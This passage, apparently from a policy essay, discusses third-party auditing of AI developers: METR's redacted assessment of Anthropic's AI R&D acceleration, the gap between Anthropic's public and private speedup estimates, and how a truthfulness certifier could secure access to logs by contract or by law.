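Three weeks later, METR published its first results from a high-access assessment. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and say whether its conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

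*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report differed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

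The public wording was consistent with the private estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to the threshold. A truthfulness certificate that gave only "below 2%" would have the same problem if the upper bound were 1.92%. Publishing the number of false answers, the sample size and the bound would prevent this without revealing trade secrets.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the science of AI risk is ready for such audits. She argues that companies don't yet make standardised claims about loss of control that outsiders could clearly confirm or refute, and that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on evaluators' opaque judgement. Her objection applies less to truthfulness. Graders may disagree about individual answers, but an auditor can test a claim such as "less than 2% of answers were false" by a method fixed in advance,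 and most of the evidence can be public.

### Access by permission and access by right

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Anthropic says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and that other details, such as those about computing power and training, are commercially sensitive. Users also have their own interest in privacy. A legal right to enter any developer's offices and read any conversation would be dangerous if held by a careless auditor, or by a government that wanted to know what its critics had asked.

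Access by permission can also be extensive and quick to arrange. Anthropic gave METR's staff employee-like access about a month after promising it, while the publishers suing OpenAI needed court orders and waited months for their sample of ChatGPT conversations. Evaluators who depend on permission can still publish unwelcome findings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reviewing an earlier report, METR (2026) published both its original assessment and an updated one that accounted for expected changes to Anthropic's text.

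This permission is a weak safeguard because the developer can revoke it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. He also considers METR understaffed for the task and too close to Anthropic socially, quoting METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR's public disagreements with Anthropic are evidence that it can be critical, but there has been no public test of what would happen after a finding that threatened a major product.

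Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. However, a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, whereas Anthropic's arrangement is voluntary. A newer proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), would partly address this difference by making embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace of development. Such a law could require embedded evaluators at both Anthropic and its competitors.

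No law yet gives a truthfulness auditor the power to demand on-site access. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that US legislation has largely stalled, but that Democrats may push for it when they take control of Congress in January. In Massachusetts, the state Senate has passed a requirement for independent evaluators to test the most capable models. *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026) reports that the House version of the bill lacks this requirement, and that the two chambers have until 5 January to agree. The Massachusetts measure concerns catastrophic risk, and the evaluators proposed by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, would check safety practices, incidents and training, so neither proposal would clearly give a truthfulness auditor access to user logs.

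A certifier has some power to demand access even without a law, because the developer wants the certificate. It can refuse to certify any developer that doesn't sign a contract letting the auditor read the logging code, run its own queries and publish its counts. The contract could let the developer redact users' details and trade secrets from the published report, with a public note of what it removed. The certifier could receive the unredacted version.

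This works only while the developer wants to take part. If it could withdraw quietly whenever an audit went badly, the public would see only the audits that went well. A model exactly at the 2% limit has just under a 5% chance of passing in any quarter, but about an 18% chance of passing at least once in four quarters. The contract should let a developer withdraw only before a quarter begins. It should also require the certifier to publish every result, including a disclaimer if the developer shuts the auditor out partway through. Only a legal right of access would let the auditor finish that audit, or examine a developer that had never asked for a certificate.
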